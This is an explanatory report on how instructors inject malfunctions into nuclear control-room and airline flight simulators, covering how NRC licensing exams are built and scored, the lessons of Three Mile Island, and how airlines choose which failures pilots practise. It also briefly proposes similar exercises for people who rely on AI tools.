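# Simulator malfunction training in aviation and nuclear control rooms as a model for AI exercises

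## What it means to inject a failure into a simulator

In a full-scope simulator, a computer model of the whole plant or aircraft drives a replica of its control room or cockpit in real time. Nuclear operators and airline pilots train in these simulators, and much of that training is practice in handling things that go wrong. An instructor switches on a malfunction, meaning a failure or degradation in the model, and the crew has to notice it, work out what it is and deal with it.

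The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* (2021), dates the first computer-based full-scope simulators for nuclear plants to the 1970s. There were few, and operators often trained on one that did not match their own plant. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, regulators in several countries set stricter requirements. By the 1990s nearly every country with nuclear plants trained its control room staff on simulators, and more than 90% of those staff used one that copied a specific plant.

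### The model, the panels and the instructor

The crew works at panels with the same meters, switches and alarm windows as the real control room. In a repeating loop, a computer reads the position of every switch, calculates what the plant would do over the next fraction of a second, and sends new values to the meters and alarms. Pacific Gas & Electric's *Diablo Canyon Simulator Four Year Certification Report* (1997), which covers the simulator of a nuclear plant in California, records that the basic rate of this loop increased from four cycles a second to eight. The patent *Training simulator for a nuclear power plant* describes a model that separates the software for the controls from the software for the systems they control, so a pump and its automatic controller can fail independently.

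The instructor works at a separate computer, the instructor station. At Diablo Canyon the session begins with a choice among stored starting conditions, such as full power or shutdown. The instructor then picks a malfunction from a menu and sets how severe it should become, how long it should take to get there, and what should start it. There are three ways to start it:

- by hand, at once;
- by time, after a set delay;
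- by event, when some value in the model crosses a threshold.

In a worked example from Pacific Gas & Electric's user's guide, one of the channels that measure reactor power fails to a reading of 120%. The reading starts climbing ten seconds after activation, takes one second to reach 120%, and returns to normal after 900 seconds. In a second version, the ten-second delay starts only when a neighbouring channel drops below 10%, and in a third it starts with a simulated earthquake. An instructor can also build a chain in which one malfunction triggers another.

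Aircraft simulators work similarly. The manual for one US Army helicopter simulator, *TM 55-6930-212-10*, lists about 220 malfunctions, up to ten of which can be active at once. Another Army manual, *TM 55-6930-214-10*, recommends inserting failures by hand when pilots first encounter them and reserving automatic insertion for advanced training, because automatic insertion may add to the trainee's workload.

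The instructor also plays the workers outside the control room, where much of a nuclear plant's equipment is. When the crew telephones for someone to open a valve, the instructor takes the call and opens it in the model. The instructor can also freeze the simulation, save its state, or return to an earlier one. Diablo Canyon's system normally stored a restart point every five minutes and kept the last twelve, so a crew could go back up to about an hour to replay a mistake.

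*Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training* (Elliott, 1980), a draft revision of the US simulator standard, required that inserting a malfunction give the operator no warning. If a screen flickers whenever the instructor presses the key, the crew learns to watch for the flicker.

### One pressure sensor, three places to break it

Suppose a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel and sends an electrical signal to a gauge on the panel, the plant computer, a low-pressure alarm, and an automatic controller that turns on heaters when the pressure drops. A second sensor on the same vessel feeds a second gauge. An instructor who wants the first gauge to read far too low can introduce the fault in three places.

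The first is the modelled equipment. The instructor cuts the electrical supply that the sensor depends on, and the model calculates the effects. The gauge drops to the bottom of its scale, and every other instrument on that supply may do the same. The crew has to notice that a group of readings failed together and recall what those instruments have in common. Reproducing this pattern correctly requires tracking many dependencies. Several entries in Pacific Gas & Electric's list of simulator corrections concern the loss of a single power supply. They include a pressure indicator that should fail low, alarms that should have come on but did not, and one alarm that came on when it should have stayed off.

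The second place to inject a failure is the signal. The supply keeps working, but the instructor falsifies what the sensor sends. Diablo Canyon's system has a separate command for these transmitter failures. The false low value reaches everything that uses the sensor, so the gauge and the plant computer agree, the alarm sounds, and the controller turns on the heaters in a vessel whose pressure was normal. The real pressure starts to climb. A second gauge reveals the fault because it rises while the first stays low. The agreement between the first gauge and the computer doesn't confirm the reading, because both take their number from the same sensor. The Diablo Canyon corrections include a case where the simulator got this wrong. The plant computer's value for one radiation monitor did not respond when the transmitter failed, which in effect gave crews a second reading to check against that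 they would not have had in the plant.

The third place to inject a failure is the display alone. The instructor overrides the link between the simulator's computer and the panel, which the IAEA calls an input/output override, and the gauge sticks at a low reading. Nothing else changes, so the alarm stays quiet, the heaters stay off, and the plant computer shows normal pressure. This is the easiest of the three faults to detect by checking other indications, and it is harmless until somebody acts on the false reading.

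A fourth explanation for a low reading is that the pressure really is low. If a valve has stuck open, for example, both gauges may be falling because both are right. A crew that has practised only with false readings could dismiss a true one. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the operators at Three Mile Island had alarms and warning indications in front of them but still did not understand that the reactor was losing coolant. A crew cannot distinguish the four cases from one gauge alone but can do so by comparing it with other evidence, which is a large part of what the crew is there to practise.

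### Instruments, equipment and automation

In an equipment failure, the equipment itself stops working properly, as when a valve sticks. In an instrument failure, the equipment works but its reading is wrong, frozen or missing. In an automation failure, an automatic system stops, acts wrongly or gives wrong advice.

The labels describe where a fault starts, but its effects can spread well beyond that. In the example, the heaters came on because of a bad sensor, although the controller worked as designed. *TM 55-6930-212-10* describes a more severe case. When the copilot's attitude indicator (the instrument that shows how the aircraft is tilted) fails, a warning flag appears on it, a caution light shows that one of the automatic flight control systems is off, and the helicopter lurches. If the automatic altitude hold was engaged, the thrust also runs away. This one fault means the pilot has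 to handle a failed instrument and automation problems at the same time.

Automation is also the hardest of the three to break on purpose, at least in some simulators. When a plant has a digital control system, the simulator's builders can write an imitation of it or install the actual control hardware and software. The actual system looks and behaves exactly like the plant's, but the IAEA lists among its possible disadvantages that instructors may be unable to insert any control system malfunctions and that the simulator may not behave the same way twice. With an imitation, developers can add whatever failures they want, but development takes longer and they have to do a lot of checking against the original.

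Some failures of each kind trigger an alarm, a light or a flag. Others are silent, so people must notice the fault themselves. Two neighbouring entries in *TM 55-6930-212-10* show the difference. If the receiver for the instrument landing system fails, warning flags appear, the needles centre and the station's identification signal cuts out. In the next entry, the needle that shows deviation from course becomes twice as sensitive, so one dot off course reads as two. The entry mentions no flag, and the needle still moves in the right direction and centres when the aircraft is on course, so a pilot could follow it for some time before suspecting anything.

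A failure can also be silent at first because it develops slowly. In one example in the Diablo Canyon guide, a tank drains over twenty minutes, beginning a minute after the generator's output falls below a set level. An alarm may eventually sound, but an operator watching the trend has a chance to catch the leak well before then.

### Fidelity and negative training

Fidelity is how closely the simulator matches the real system in appearance, behaviour and timing. The draft standard from Elliott set numerical limits for part of this. In steady operation, the most important values had to be within 2% of the real plant's, and other displayed values within 10% or at least close enough not to detract from training. During failures and other rapid changes, readings had to move in the right direction, by about the right amount and in the right time, and the simulator had to sound an alarm only when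 the plant would have, and every time it would have.

The danger of poor fidelity is negative training, in which practice teaches a response that is wrong in the real system. The IAEA lists operators' training on a vendor's simulator that differed significantly from their control room among the contributing causes at Three Mile Island. Smaller mismatches can also do harm. One of the Diablo Canyon corrections concerns a salt leak that "is too clearly indicated" on the affected quadrant, presumably of the condenser, where seawater can get in. The simulator showed the leak more clearly than the plant would have, and a crew that had learned to wait for such a clear sign might have waited too long.

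Fidelity is also hardest to check for failures. Engineers can compare a simulator's normal operation with data the plant produces every day. The plant produces very little data on severe accidents, and for those Elliott's draft relied on design calculations or whatever other information was available. A simulator can therefore match the plant closely in normal operation but depend on an untested prediction when the instructor injects a failure.

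### Scenarios, and the four uses of a simulator

Instructors usually work from a scenario, a scripted sequence of starting conditions and malfunctions with the responses expected of the crew. The IAEA reproduces a template with one column for events and the instructor's notes, one for the simulator commands and one for what the trainees should do. It also includes briefings for the people who play outside roles, and it ends with the simulator frozen and a discussion in which the trainees criticise their own performance first. *Automating the Simulator Testing and Data Collection Process* (Magi and Dimitri-Hakim, 2012) describes a simulator maker's tool that injects malfunctions automatically and takes different branches depending on what the trainees do. Nuclear regulation long relied on required lists of failures, while airlines have more say in designing their own scenarios.

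The most familiar use of injected failures is teaching, where an instructor can stop the simulation, explain and go back. A licensing test uses the same simulator, but the examiner has to give every candidate a comparable problem, and the standard for passing has to be fixed beforehand.

The third use is testing a new control-room design. A plant that is replacing its old dials with screens can install the screens in the simulator first, let operators work through failures with them, and correct the design before changing the real control room. The fourth use is research. Hall and colleagues point out that a training simulator has to copy one plant exactly and is hard to reconfigure, whereas researchers want to swap displays and plant models to see how people respond. Their laboratory, at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, uses glass-top panels that staff can rearrange to resemble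 different control rooms. Researchers also struggle to get time on training simulators. A 1992 survey that Hall and colleagues cite found that they were in use for an average of 2,000 hours a year, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that schedules can be full months ahead.

The most obvious reason to practise failures in a simulator is that practising them on a running reactor or a full airliner could kill people. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), a paper on a newer nuclear simulation system, adds that training on real plant equipment is either prohibited or very expensive. Real equipment also doesn't always give good practice. *Setting failures*, part of the documentation for the flight simulator Prepar3D, explains that a pilot in a real aircraft can rehearse an instrument failure only by covering the dial. This teaches the pilot to fly without the instrument but not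 to notice when an instrument is giving false readings, because the pilot already knows which one has failed and when.

Operators also cannot rely on experience on the job to learn how to handle failures, especially as machines become more reliable. In the foreword to its simulator standard, the American Nuclear Society (2019) observes that many plants now run steadily through a whole fuel cycle, so operators get fewer chances to learn from plant events and depend more on the simulator for that experience.

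People who rely on AI tools may be in a similar position. Users of a tool that is usually right get little practice catching its errors, and a wrong answer often looks just like a good one. Exercise designers could use the instructor's methods by placing a known error in the tool's output, or by switching the tool off and having people do the work without it. They would also face some of the instructor's problems, including how to make real software fail at a chosen moment and how to avoid teaching people to look for the wrong signs. Can this practice prepare people who work with AI tools, as it is meant to prepare operators and pilots?

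## The failures nuclear operators are trained and tested on

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 began with a fairly ordinary fault, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let off excess pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and reactor coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

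A light on the panel was meant to tell the operators whether the valve was open. The designers had connected it to the valve's electrical command, so it went out when the control system ordered the valve to close, whether or not the valve moved. The operators saw that the light was off and concluded that the valve was shut. Because the light was working as designed, an instructor choosing from a list of broken instruments would never have come across this problem.

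A second, accurate reading also misled the operators. The pressuriser is a tank, part water and part steam, that keeps the cooling system at the right pressure. The operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole system held. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. Instructors had taught the operators not to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically.

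The Three Mile Island crew had trained on a simulator run by Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the simulator could not at the time show the water level rising while the pressure fell, so the crew had not practised this kind of leak on it. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and escaped serious damage, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

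So the simulator's model could not produce the pattern, and the people who planned the training had not asked for it. A better model would have helped little unless someone had also thought to simulate the valve sticking open.

### From the accident to a legal requirement

In 1982 Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors and the people who operate them, to write rules on simulator training. The Federal Register (2001) recounts earlier doubts about relying on simulators, because the technology was uncertain and few plants had their own.

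The NRC amended its rules in 1987. From then on, every operating test, which is the practical part of the licensing examination, had to take place partly on a walk through the plant and partly on a simulator. The simulator had to be one that the NRC had approved or that the plant's owner had certified as a copy of the plant. Candidates also had to make five significant changes to the power or reactivity of the real reactor before they could qualify. (Reactivity describes whether the chain reaction is growing, shrinking or holding steady.)

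By 2001 the NRC trusted simulators enough to relax that last requirement. Its final rule, *Operator License Eligibility and Use of Simulation Facilities in Operator Licensing*, let candidates gain part of this experience on a simulator of their plant. Vick and Goodman's *Implementation of 10 CFR 55.46 "Simulation Facilities"* lists better technology and more than 14 years of successful use among the reasons for the change.

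The 2001 rule also changed how owners check their simulators. Previously, owners tested them on a four-year schedule, running a quarter of the tests each year. In its replies to comments, the NRC agreed that this schedule was hard to combine with scenario-based testing, which the industry standard had adopted in 1998. In scenario-based testing, staff run a training or examination scenario and check how the simulator behaves throughout. This focuses testing on sequences that crews will meet, including combinations of failures that separate tests could miss. But a malfunction that nobody writes into a scenario may go unchecked for years.

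### What operators have to practise

Part 55 of the NRC's regulations covers operators' licences. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 55.45 Operating tests* (2014) lists 13 items, and examiners test candidates on a representative sample of them. Two items concern the kind of problem that the crew at Three Mile Island failed to handle. One requires candidates to identify alarms and signals and take the right remedial action, and the other requires them to know the significance of instrument readings. Another item is the ability to work as part of a control room team.

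A licence lasts six years, but operators train and take tests throughout. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a requalification programme that repeats at least every 24 months, with a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. Operators who work fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before returning to licensed duties.

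The same rule lists 27 operations and failures for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators must perform 12 of them every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor, changing its power by hand, and dealing with a loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater. They must perform the other 15 every two years.

Most of the entries on instruments and automation are in the two-year group:

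- loss of a channel in the protective system, which shuts the reactor down automatically;
- malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity;
- malfunction of the system that controls the coolant's pressure or volume;
- failure of a nuclear instrument, which measures the reactor's power.

The split presumably reflects how much damage each event could do by itself. Three Mile Island is a reason to be wary of that ranking, because the leak there was manageable and the crew made it far worse by misunderstanding their instruments. None of the 27 entries specifies whether the failure should set off an alarm. An operator can meet the requirement for a failed nuclear instrument with a failure that sets off an alarm at once, and get no practice at noticing a silent one.

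A plant doesn't have to follow the list. The NRC may instead approve a programme based on a "systems approach to training", in which the plant analyses its operators' jobs, uses that analysis to set learning objectives, and builds the training around them. This lets a plant concentrate on its own weak points, but the quality of the training depends on how well the analysts anticipate what could go wrong.

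### What the simulator has to reproduce

The eCFR's *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities* requires a plant's simulator to respond as the plant would to operators' actions and to the normal and accident conditions the simulator was designed to reproduce. It must be good enough for the 13 test items and for all of the 27 operations and failures that apply to the plant. If candidates use the simulator instead of the real reactor to make their required reactivity changes, its model must match the reactor's most recent fuel load.

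The current edition of the industry standard, ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), usually called ANSI/ANS-3.5, was reaffirmed in 2024. It is a successor to the draft that Elliott published in 1980. It covers what a simulator must be able to do but not how a training programme should use it, so a plant can own a simulator that meets the standard and still give its crews poorly chosen exercises.

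Pacific Gas & Electric's records show how one plant applied the 1985 edition. Diablo Canyon's test schedule has 24 numbered groups of malfunctions. Many concern pipes, pumps and electrical supplies, but several affect what the operators can see or what the automation does:

- failure of automatic controls that affect reactivity and the removal of heat from the core;
- failure of nuclear instruments;
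- failure of process instruments (which measure such things as pressure, level and flow), alarms and control systems;
- passive malfunctions in safety systems and emergency feedwater, in which equipment fails to act when it should;
- failure of the system that shuts the reactor down automatically.

The third entry covers a wide range of failures, because a control room has hundreds of process instruments and alarms, and they can read high, read low, freeze or drift. Diablo Canyon's schedule put all of these under a single numbered test, due in 1994 and again in 1998. The test for failed automatic shutdown was due in 1996 and 2000. It has no direct counterpart among the 27 items in the requalification rule, although those items include an inability to drive the control rods and conditions that call for emergency injection of boron, which slows the chain reaction.

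Every year, Diablo Canyon staff also checked that the simulator held steady at 100%, 75% and 50% power, then put it through ten large disturbances. In one, a relief or safety valve on the pressuriser sticks open, the high-pressure emergency cooling stays off, and the pressure slowly falls until the coolant is about to boil. This closely resembles the Three Mile Island accident and tests the pattern that the Babcock & Wilcox simulator could not show.

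Another annual test checked that the simulator ran in real time. If the computer falls behind, a crew may believe it has two minutes to act when it would have only one in the plant. The same starting condition, malfunction and operator actions should also produce the same result each time. Otherwise, two crews could take the same examination and face different problems.

The NRC accepts in its *Simulator FAQs* that a detailed comparison of every value may be impractical deep into an emergency, where plant data are scarce. It still expects experts to confirm after a scenario-based test that the important readings moved in the right direction, every expected alarm and automatic action occurred, and no unexpected ones did. Extra alarms, like missing ones, can cause negative training.

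The simulator also has to match the plant as it changes. Between 1993 and 1997 Diablo Canyon replaced its alarm system and its display of safety readings, switched from an analogue to a digital reactor protection system, and changed the simulator to match. The NRC's rule requires owners to correct discrepancies in the model and hardware but sets no deadline for doing so. Owners must also keep testing for as long as they use the simulator, and let the NRC see any test failures still uncorrected at the time of an examination. In April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Refines Rules for Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026), the NRC asked for comments on an update to its simulator guidance that follows the newer industry standard.

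### How an examination is built

A licensing examination must determine in a few hours whether each candidate can run the plant safely, and the result must be defensible if a failed candidate objects. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021, Revision 12, September 2021) sets out how to do this. Candidates work in crews of up to three, and examiners grade each candidate individually. A crew normally goes through two or three scenarios, each usually lasting 60 to 90 minutes.

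Each candidate has to face a minimum number of events over the whole simulator test. The minimum depends on whether the licence is for a reactor operator, who works the controls, or a senior operator, who directs the crew.

| Type of event | Reactor operator | Senior operator, no earlier licence | Senior operator, promoted from reactor operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument or component failure | 4 | 4 | 2 |
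| Major transient | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Manual control of an automatic function | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Use of the technical specifications | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Normal change in operation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in reactivity | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A major transient is an event serious enough to trigger the plant's protective systems, such as a large leak. The technical specifications are the part of the plant's licence that limits how the plant may run and sets out what the crew must do when safety equipment is out of service.

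The table counts instrument and component failures together, so four faulty pumps and valves would satisfy the first row. The NRC expects authors to use both kinds and spread them over different systems, but the minimum alone doesn't guarantee that a candidate sees a false reading.

A failure also counts only if it makes the candidate take an action that an examiner can verify, such as starting a pump or moving a control into manual. Telephoning a colleague to open a valve doesn't count, nor does checking that a digital controller has rejected a bad signal by itself. The NRC has a good reason for this rule, since an examiner cannot see what a silent candidate understands, but it pushes exam writers towards failures that demand action. Sometimes the right response to a strange reading is to recognise it as false and leave the controls alone, and a candidate who does that earns no credit towards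 the minimum.

Each scenario should also include:

- two to four abnormal events;
- one or two major transients;
- one or two further failures after the crew has started on its emergency procedures;
- at least two critical tasks.

Only the last number is a strict minimum. The failures during the emergency should affect what the crew decides to do. For example, losing the only available high-pressure pump during a small leak changes the crew's strategy, but an emergency cooling pump failing to start during a very large leak may not.

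The NRC wants authors to draw on reports of real events whenever possible, and to use the plant's risk assessment to find the accident sequences most likely to damage the core. After the Davis-Besse event, nobody took the first of these steps for Three Mile Island. A risk assessment can make an accident look unlikely because it assumes that operators will almost certainly do the right thing. Those operator actions might then never appear on a list of the biggest risks, so the NRC tells authors to consider them too.

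The NRC also prefers faults that develop gradually, such as a small leak that grows or a pump that vibrates before it fails, because examiners can learn a lot from how a crew handles a worsening condition. If a pipe bursts suddenly, the operators may have little to do at first except watch. Scenario writers may not alter the simulator's model to make an accident more severe, and several pipes should not break in one scenario unless a common cause such as an earthquake links the breaks. If examiners speed up a slow process to save time, they have to tell the crew, who might otherwise waste time on readings that are changing impossibly fast or leave with a wrong idea of how the plant behaves.

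Malfunctions are hard to pace in an examination. If they come too quickly, one can hide another, and the examiner cannot tell whether the crew missed the first. If they come too slowly, the wait itself causes stress, because candidates know that something is going to happen. Because candidates are watching for the next fault, no examination can fully measure how an operator would respond six hours into a quiet night shift.

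#### Keeping the failures unpredictable

Candidates talk to each other, and plants keep banks of old scenarios, so the NRC limits the reuse of scenarios. Every scenario must be new or significantly modified. At least two of its events must either be absent from the plant's previous two licensing examinations or require different actions than they did then. Examiners may give several crews the same scenario on the same day if they keep the crews apart, but they may not repeat it on a later day.

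Scenario writers also have to avoid predictable sequences of malfunctions. If every small leak in a steam generator tube led to a rupture, crews would start preparing for the rupture as soon as they saw the leak. They would respond correctly in the simulator by relying on a pattern that would not hold in the plant. The NRC asks writers to vary the early events that lead to a major transient, the starting power, and the equipment already out of service.

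#### Critical tasks

A critical task is an action that would have serious safety consequences if the crew omitted it or did it wrong. Scenario writers include some critical tasks in advance, and examiners can add others afterwards if a candidate creates a danger the writers had not foreseen. For each task, the NRC requires a cue that the action is needed, an action the crew can carry out, feedback to the crew on whether it is working, and an objective standard for examiners to judge success.

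The standard is the easiest part to get wrong. The NRC's example of a flawed one is an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). It has no lower limit, so an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero, start the pump and technically pass. A usable standard needs a point at which the operator has failed. The NRC prefers a point with a physical or procedural meaning, such as the loss of a safety function or having to switch to a different emergency procedure.

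A critical task needs a standard that the examiner can measure objectively, so "understanding" a plant response or observing that a system has responded cannot be the standard. Declaring the right level of emergency doesn't qualify as a critical task either. The candidate gets a cue and can do it correctly, but nothing in the simulated plant changes to show whether the declaration was right.

Taking over from an automatic safety system counts as critical only if the automatic system has failed to start.

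### A false pressure reading, step by step

The following scenario is invented, but it follows the NRC's rules and uses a common type of instrument failure. The plant is a pressurised-water reactor running at full power, with a normal coolant pressure of about 2,235 psi. Four separate channels measure the pressure in the pressuriser. All four feed the protective system, and one also feeds the automatic pressure controller.

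On the examiner's signal, the simulator operator makes that channel fail high, so its reading climbs to 2,500 psi within a few seconds. In response to the false signal, the controller automatically turns off the pressuriser's heaters and opens the valves that spray cooler water into the steam. The real pressure starts to fall, but the reactor keeps running because the protective system needs at least two channels to agree before it shuts the reactor down.

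The crew hears a high-pressure alarm and sees one pressure gauge at the top of its scale. The other three start near normal and then drift down together. If the pressure were high, all four should show it. The operator can also see that the spray valves are open and the heaters are off, which explains why the three good channels are falling. The alarm is misleading, because the plant's actual problem is low pressure.

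The operator switches the controls to manual, closes the spray valves and turns the heaters back on. The senior operator opens the relevant abnormal procedure and has the crew transfer the controller to a good channel. The senior operator also has to recognise that the failed channel is inoperable, find the right entry in the technical specifications and follow the actions it requires. The examiners can move on once the pressure is steady and the senior operator has decided which entry applies.

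Before the test, the scenario writers record on a form the trigger, the symptoms, each expected action in order and the point at which the event ends. They also run the scenario on the simulator to make sure it works.

Next in the scenario, one of the main feedwater pumps begins to vibrate, and the crew reduces power. Some minutes later the plant loses all its main feedwater. This should shut the reactor down automatically, but the automatic system fails, so the crew's first critical task is to shut it down by hand. An auxiliary feedwater pump then fails to start automatically, and the second critical task is to start it by hand. The limit for that task could be the point where the crew would have to switch to the emergency procedure for loss of heat removal through the steam generators.

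The three automation problems in this scenario call for different judgements. The pressure controller is working properly but receiving bad information, so the operator has to stop it from acting. The shutdown system and the auxiliary pump have failed to act, so the operator has to do their work. A crew that had learned only to "take manual control when the automation fails" would have most trouble with the pressure controller, because it hasn't failed.

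### How the examiners score it

Examiners grade candidates on several competencies, including diagnosing events, using procedures, operating controls and communicating. Senior operators must also show they can direct the crew and apply the technical specifications. Each competency has three or four rating factors, and each factor starts with 3 points. An ordinary deficiency usually loses the candidate 1 point, a significant one loses 2, and a failed critical task loses 3. Examiners deduct less for communication lapses, and nothing for the first lapse in each communication factor.

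Suppose the operator in the example takes too long to close the spray valves. If the delay breaks the plant's standard for operator performance but the crew recovers, it is an ordinary deficiency. If the pressure falls past a limit in the technical specifications, the senior operator must make a second decision, which the examiners grade separately. If the pressure falls so far that the reactor shuts down automatically, the delay becomes a significant deficiency, because a correct response would have prevented the shutdown.

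Examiners mark a candidate down for a mistake even if a colleague steps in. For example, an operator who is about to open the spray valves further when another crew member says "stop" still gets the deficiency. When the mistake concerns a critical task, the examiners judge it by what would have happened without the correction. This makes sense for an individual licence, although good crews avoid accidents partly by catching each other's mistakes.

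The examiners multiply each factor's score by a weight, and the weights within a competency add up to 1. To pass, a candidate must normally score above 1.8 out of 3 in every competency and fail no more than one critical task. A lower grade in communication is acceptable if it is above 1.0 and every other grade is at least 2.0.

A little algebra shows how forgiving this is. Suppose a candidate makes one mistake outside communication, it affects one factor, and everything else is perfect. If that factor has weight *w*, the competency grade is:

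- 3 − *w* after an ordinary deficiency, which always passes;
- 3 − 2*w* after a significant deficiency, which passes if *w* is below 0.6;
- 3 − 3*w* after a failed critical task, which passes if *w* is below 0.4.

With three equally weighted factors, failing one critical task gives a grade of 2.0, so a candidate can fail a task that matters to safety and still pass. A candidate who fails a second critical task fails whatever the other grades are. The examiner can also recommend failing someone for a single mistake with serious safety consequences, or passing someone whose several mistakes had little effect on safety, but must justify the recommendation in writing and get agreement from NRC headquarters.

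One such failure can arguably be tolerated, because a scenario lasts about an hour, contains far more trouble than most operators meet in a year, and may catch a competent person at a bad moment. The score also measures performance only in that scenario, not the probability that the same person would notice a false reading at work. Experiments that give nuclear crews misleading readings test this more directly.

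### A fire that did not follow the script

On 28 March 2010, an electrical cable failed at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina and started a fire. A circuit breaker that should have isolated the fault did not open. The disturbance shut down the reactor and affected equipment elsewhere in the plant. The crew did not notice for some time that the seals on the reactor coolant pumps were getting too little cooling. About four hours later, operators tried to restore part of the electrical system without isolating the original fault, and started a second fire. NRC inspectors found weaknesses in the crew's training and in the plant's procedures and equipment.

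One electrical fault gave the crew a confusing set of symptoms all at once. Exam writers try to avoid this by spacing events out and making sure that one doesn't completely hide another, because otherwise they can't grade the response fairly. Those rules are sound for a test, but they make it tidier than some real emergencies. In training, an instructor can let one failure hide another, stop the simulation when the crew loses track, and go back over what each person saw.

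### New reactors and fewer fixed lists

The lists in Part 55 suit the large water-cooled reactors that the United States has run for decades, but they make less sense for designs that have no steam generators or use a different coolant. Nuclear News reported in March 2026 that the NRC had finalised Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors.

Under the eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, the company that runs the plant designs its own training and examinations, including the criteria for passing, and the NRC has to approve them. The rule sets no fixed list of failures. The company has to show that its examinations are valid and reliable and that its simulator lets people learn and demonstrate the skills they need to work safely. The NRC reviews each initial examination in advance, then either gives the examination itself or lets the company give it.

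Operators under Part 53 must take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months, while Part 55 requires an operating test every year. Anyone who fails must stop licensed work until they retrain and pass a new examination. The company proposes its own way of keeping operators in practice, instead of using Part 55's fixed number of shifts. The company must also promptly correct discrepancies in the simulator or justify why they will not affect its performance.

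Britain already gives the companies that run nuclear plants more of this responsibility. The company that holds the site licence must appoint suitably qualified people to control safety-related operations. The nuclear regulator oversees how it does so but does not license individual control room staff.

Letting the company choose which failures to practise helps when designs are new, since a list written for older plants could waste time on failures that cannot happen and miss ones that can. But it also removes a safeguard against omissions. Under Part 55, a plant that uses the standard list has to practise a failed nuclear instrument every two years, even if its managers think such a failure unlikely. Under Part 53, the company has to think of including a misleading instrument in its programme, and the NRC has to notice if it doesn't.

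Part 55 may also change. In February 2026, the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed it among the regulations due for revision. In September, gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reported that the agency had proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules for existing and new plants, to remove outdated requirements and allow more flexibility.

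## How airlines choose the failures their pilots practise

Airlines, like nuclear plants, began with fixed lists of failures, and regulators have gradually let airlines choose more of the failures themselves. Pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers. A session may consist of prescribed exercises or a whole simulated flight in which something goes wrong, or it may follow a programme the airline builds from data on accidents and everyday flying.

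### The manoeuvre check

The classic exercise is an engine failure at take-off. Every take-off has a decision speed, V1, beyond which the crew should normally carry on even if an engine fails, because too little runway may remain to stop. The instructor fails an engine just after V1. The remaining thrust pushes the aircraft to one side, so the pilot has to keep it straight, lift off and climb at the right speed on reduced power. Under *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2021), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on its training rules, the crew has to complete the vital actions from memory and then follow the checklist, and the pilot has to keep speed and heading within set limits. The exercise ends once the aircraft is climbing steadily, and the instructor can then reset the simulator to the runway for another try.

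Part 121 of the US aviation regulations, which covers scheduled airlines, requires captains to pass a proficiency check every 12 months and to complete either a check or an approved simulator course every six months. The checks are built around a list of manoeuvres that includes a rejected take-off, an engine failure just after V1, and a landing with an engine out. Later amendments added training in stalls and unreliable airspeed.

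A manoeuvre check gives every pilot nearly the same problem, and an examiner can score much of it against numerical limits. It suits responses that pilots have no time to reason out and that fade without practice. But it shows little about whether a pilot would notice or diagnose a failure, because by the third take-off of a check, pilots have a good idea of which failure to expect.

The exercise also depends on a simulator that handles like the aircraft. Part 60 of the US regulations grades full-flight simulators from A to D, with D the most demanding, and requires tests against data from the real aircraft. If a component breaks, the company responsible normally has 30 days to repair it. Until it does, nobody may use the simulator for a required manoeuvre that depends on that component. The NRC's rule for nuclear simulators sets no repair deadline.

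A good simulator doesn't help if the list of failures pilots practise in it is out of date. According to the *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013), published by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national training requirements are based largely on accidents in early jets. Regulators assumed that repeating an event in training was enough to reduce the risk, and they added more events as new accidents happened. The lists filled the available time, and training became a matter of completing them.

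Aircraft became so reliable that many accidents happened with nothing broken. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 were relying on the automatic throttle to hold their speed as they approached San Francisco. They had set it up wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026, *Flight rules for clinical AI*). An instructor working through a list of malfunctions would not have had them practise for that problem.

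### A whole flight in real time

In a line-oriented scenario, the crew fly an ordinary airline trip in real time. ("Line" flying is the industry term for normal service.) They get a flight plan, prepare the aircraft and take off. The instructor plays air traffic control and the cabin crew, and normally gives no help if the flight is an assessment.

One of ICAO's examples starts during the descent, when the cabin crew report hearing water below the forward galley. A toilet pipe may be leaking, and electronic equipment then begins to fail. The pilots have to connect the failures to the water, work out what might fail next, divide the tasks and decide how soon to land.

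A scenario like this can show whether a crew notices a problem while busy with other things, and whether they deal with the most important part first. It uses a lot of simulator time per failure. ICAO recommends building an evaluation around only one or two topics. Crews make different decisions, so two crews who start with the same scenario can have quite different flights, and the instructor has to compare them by judgement.

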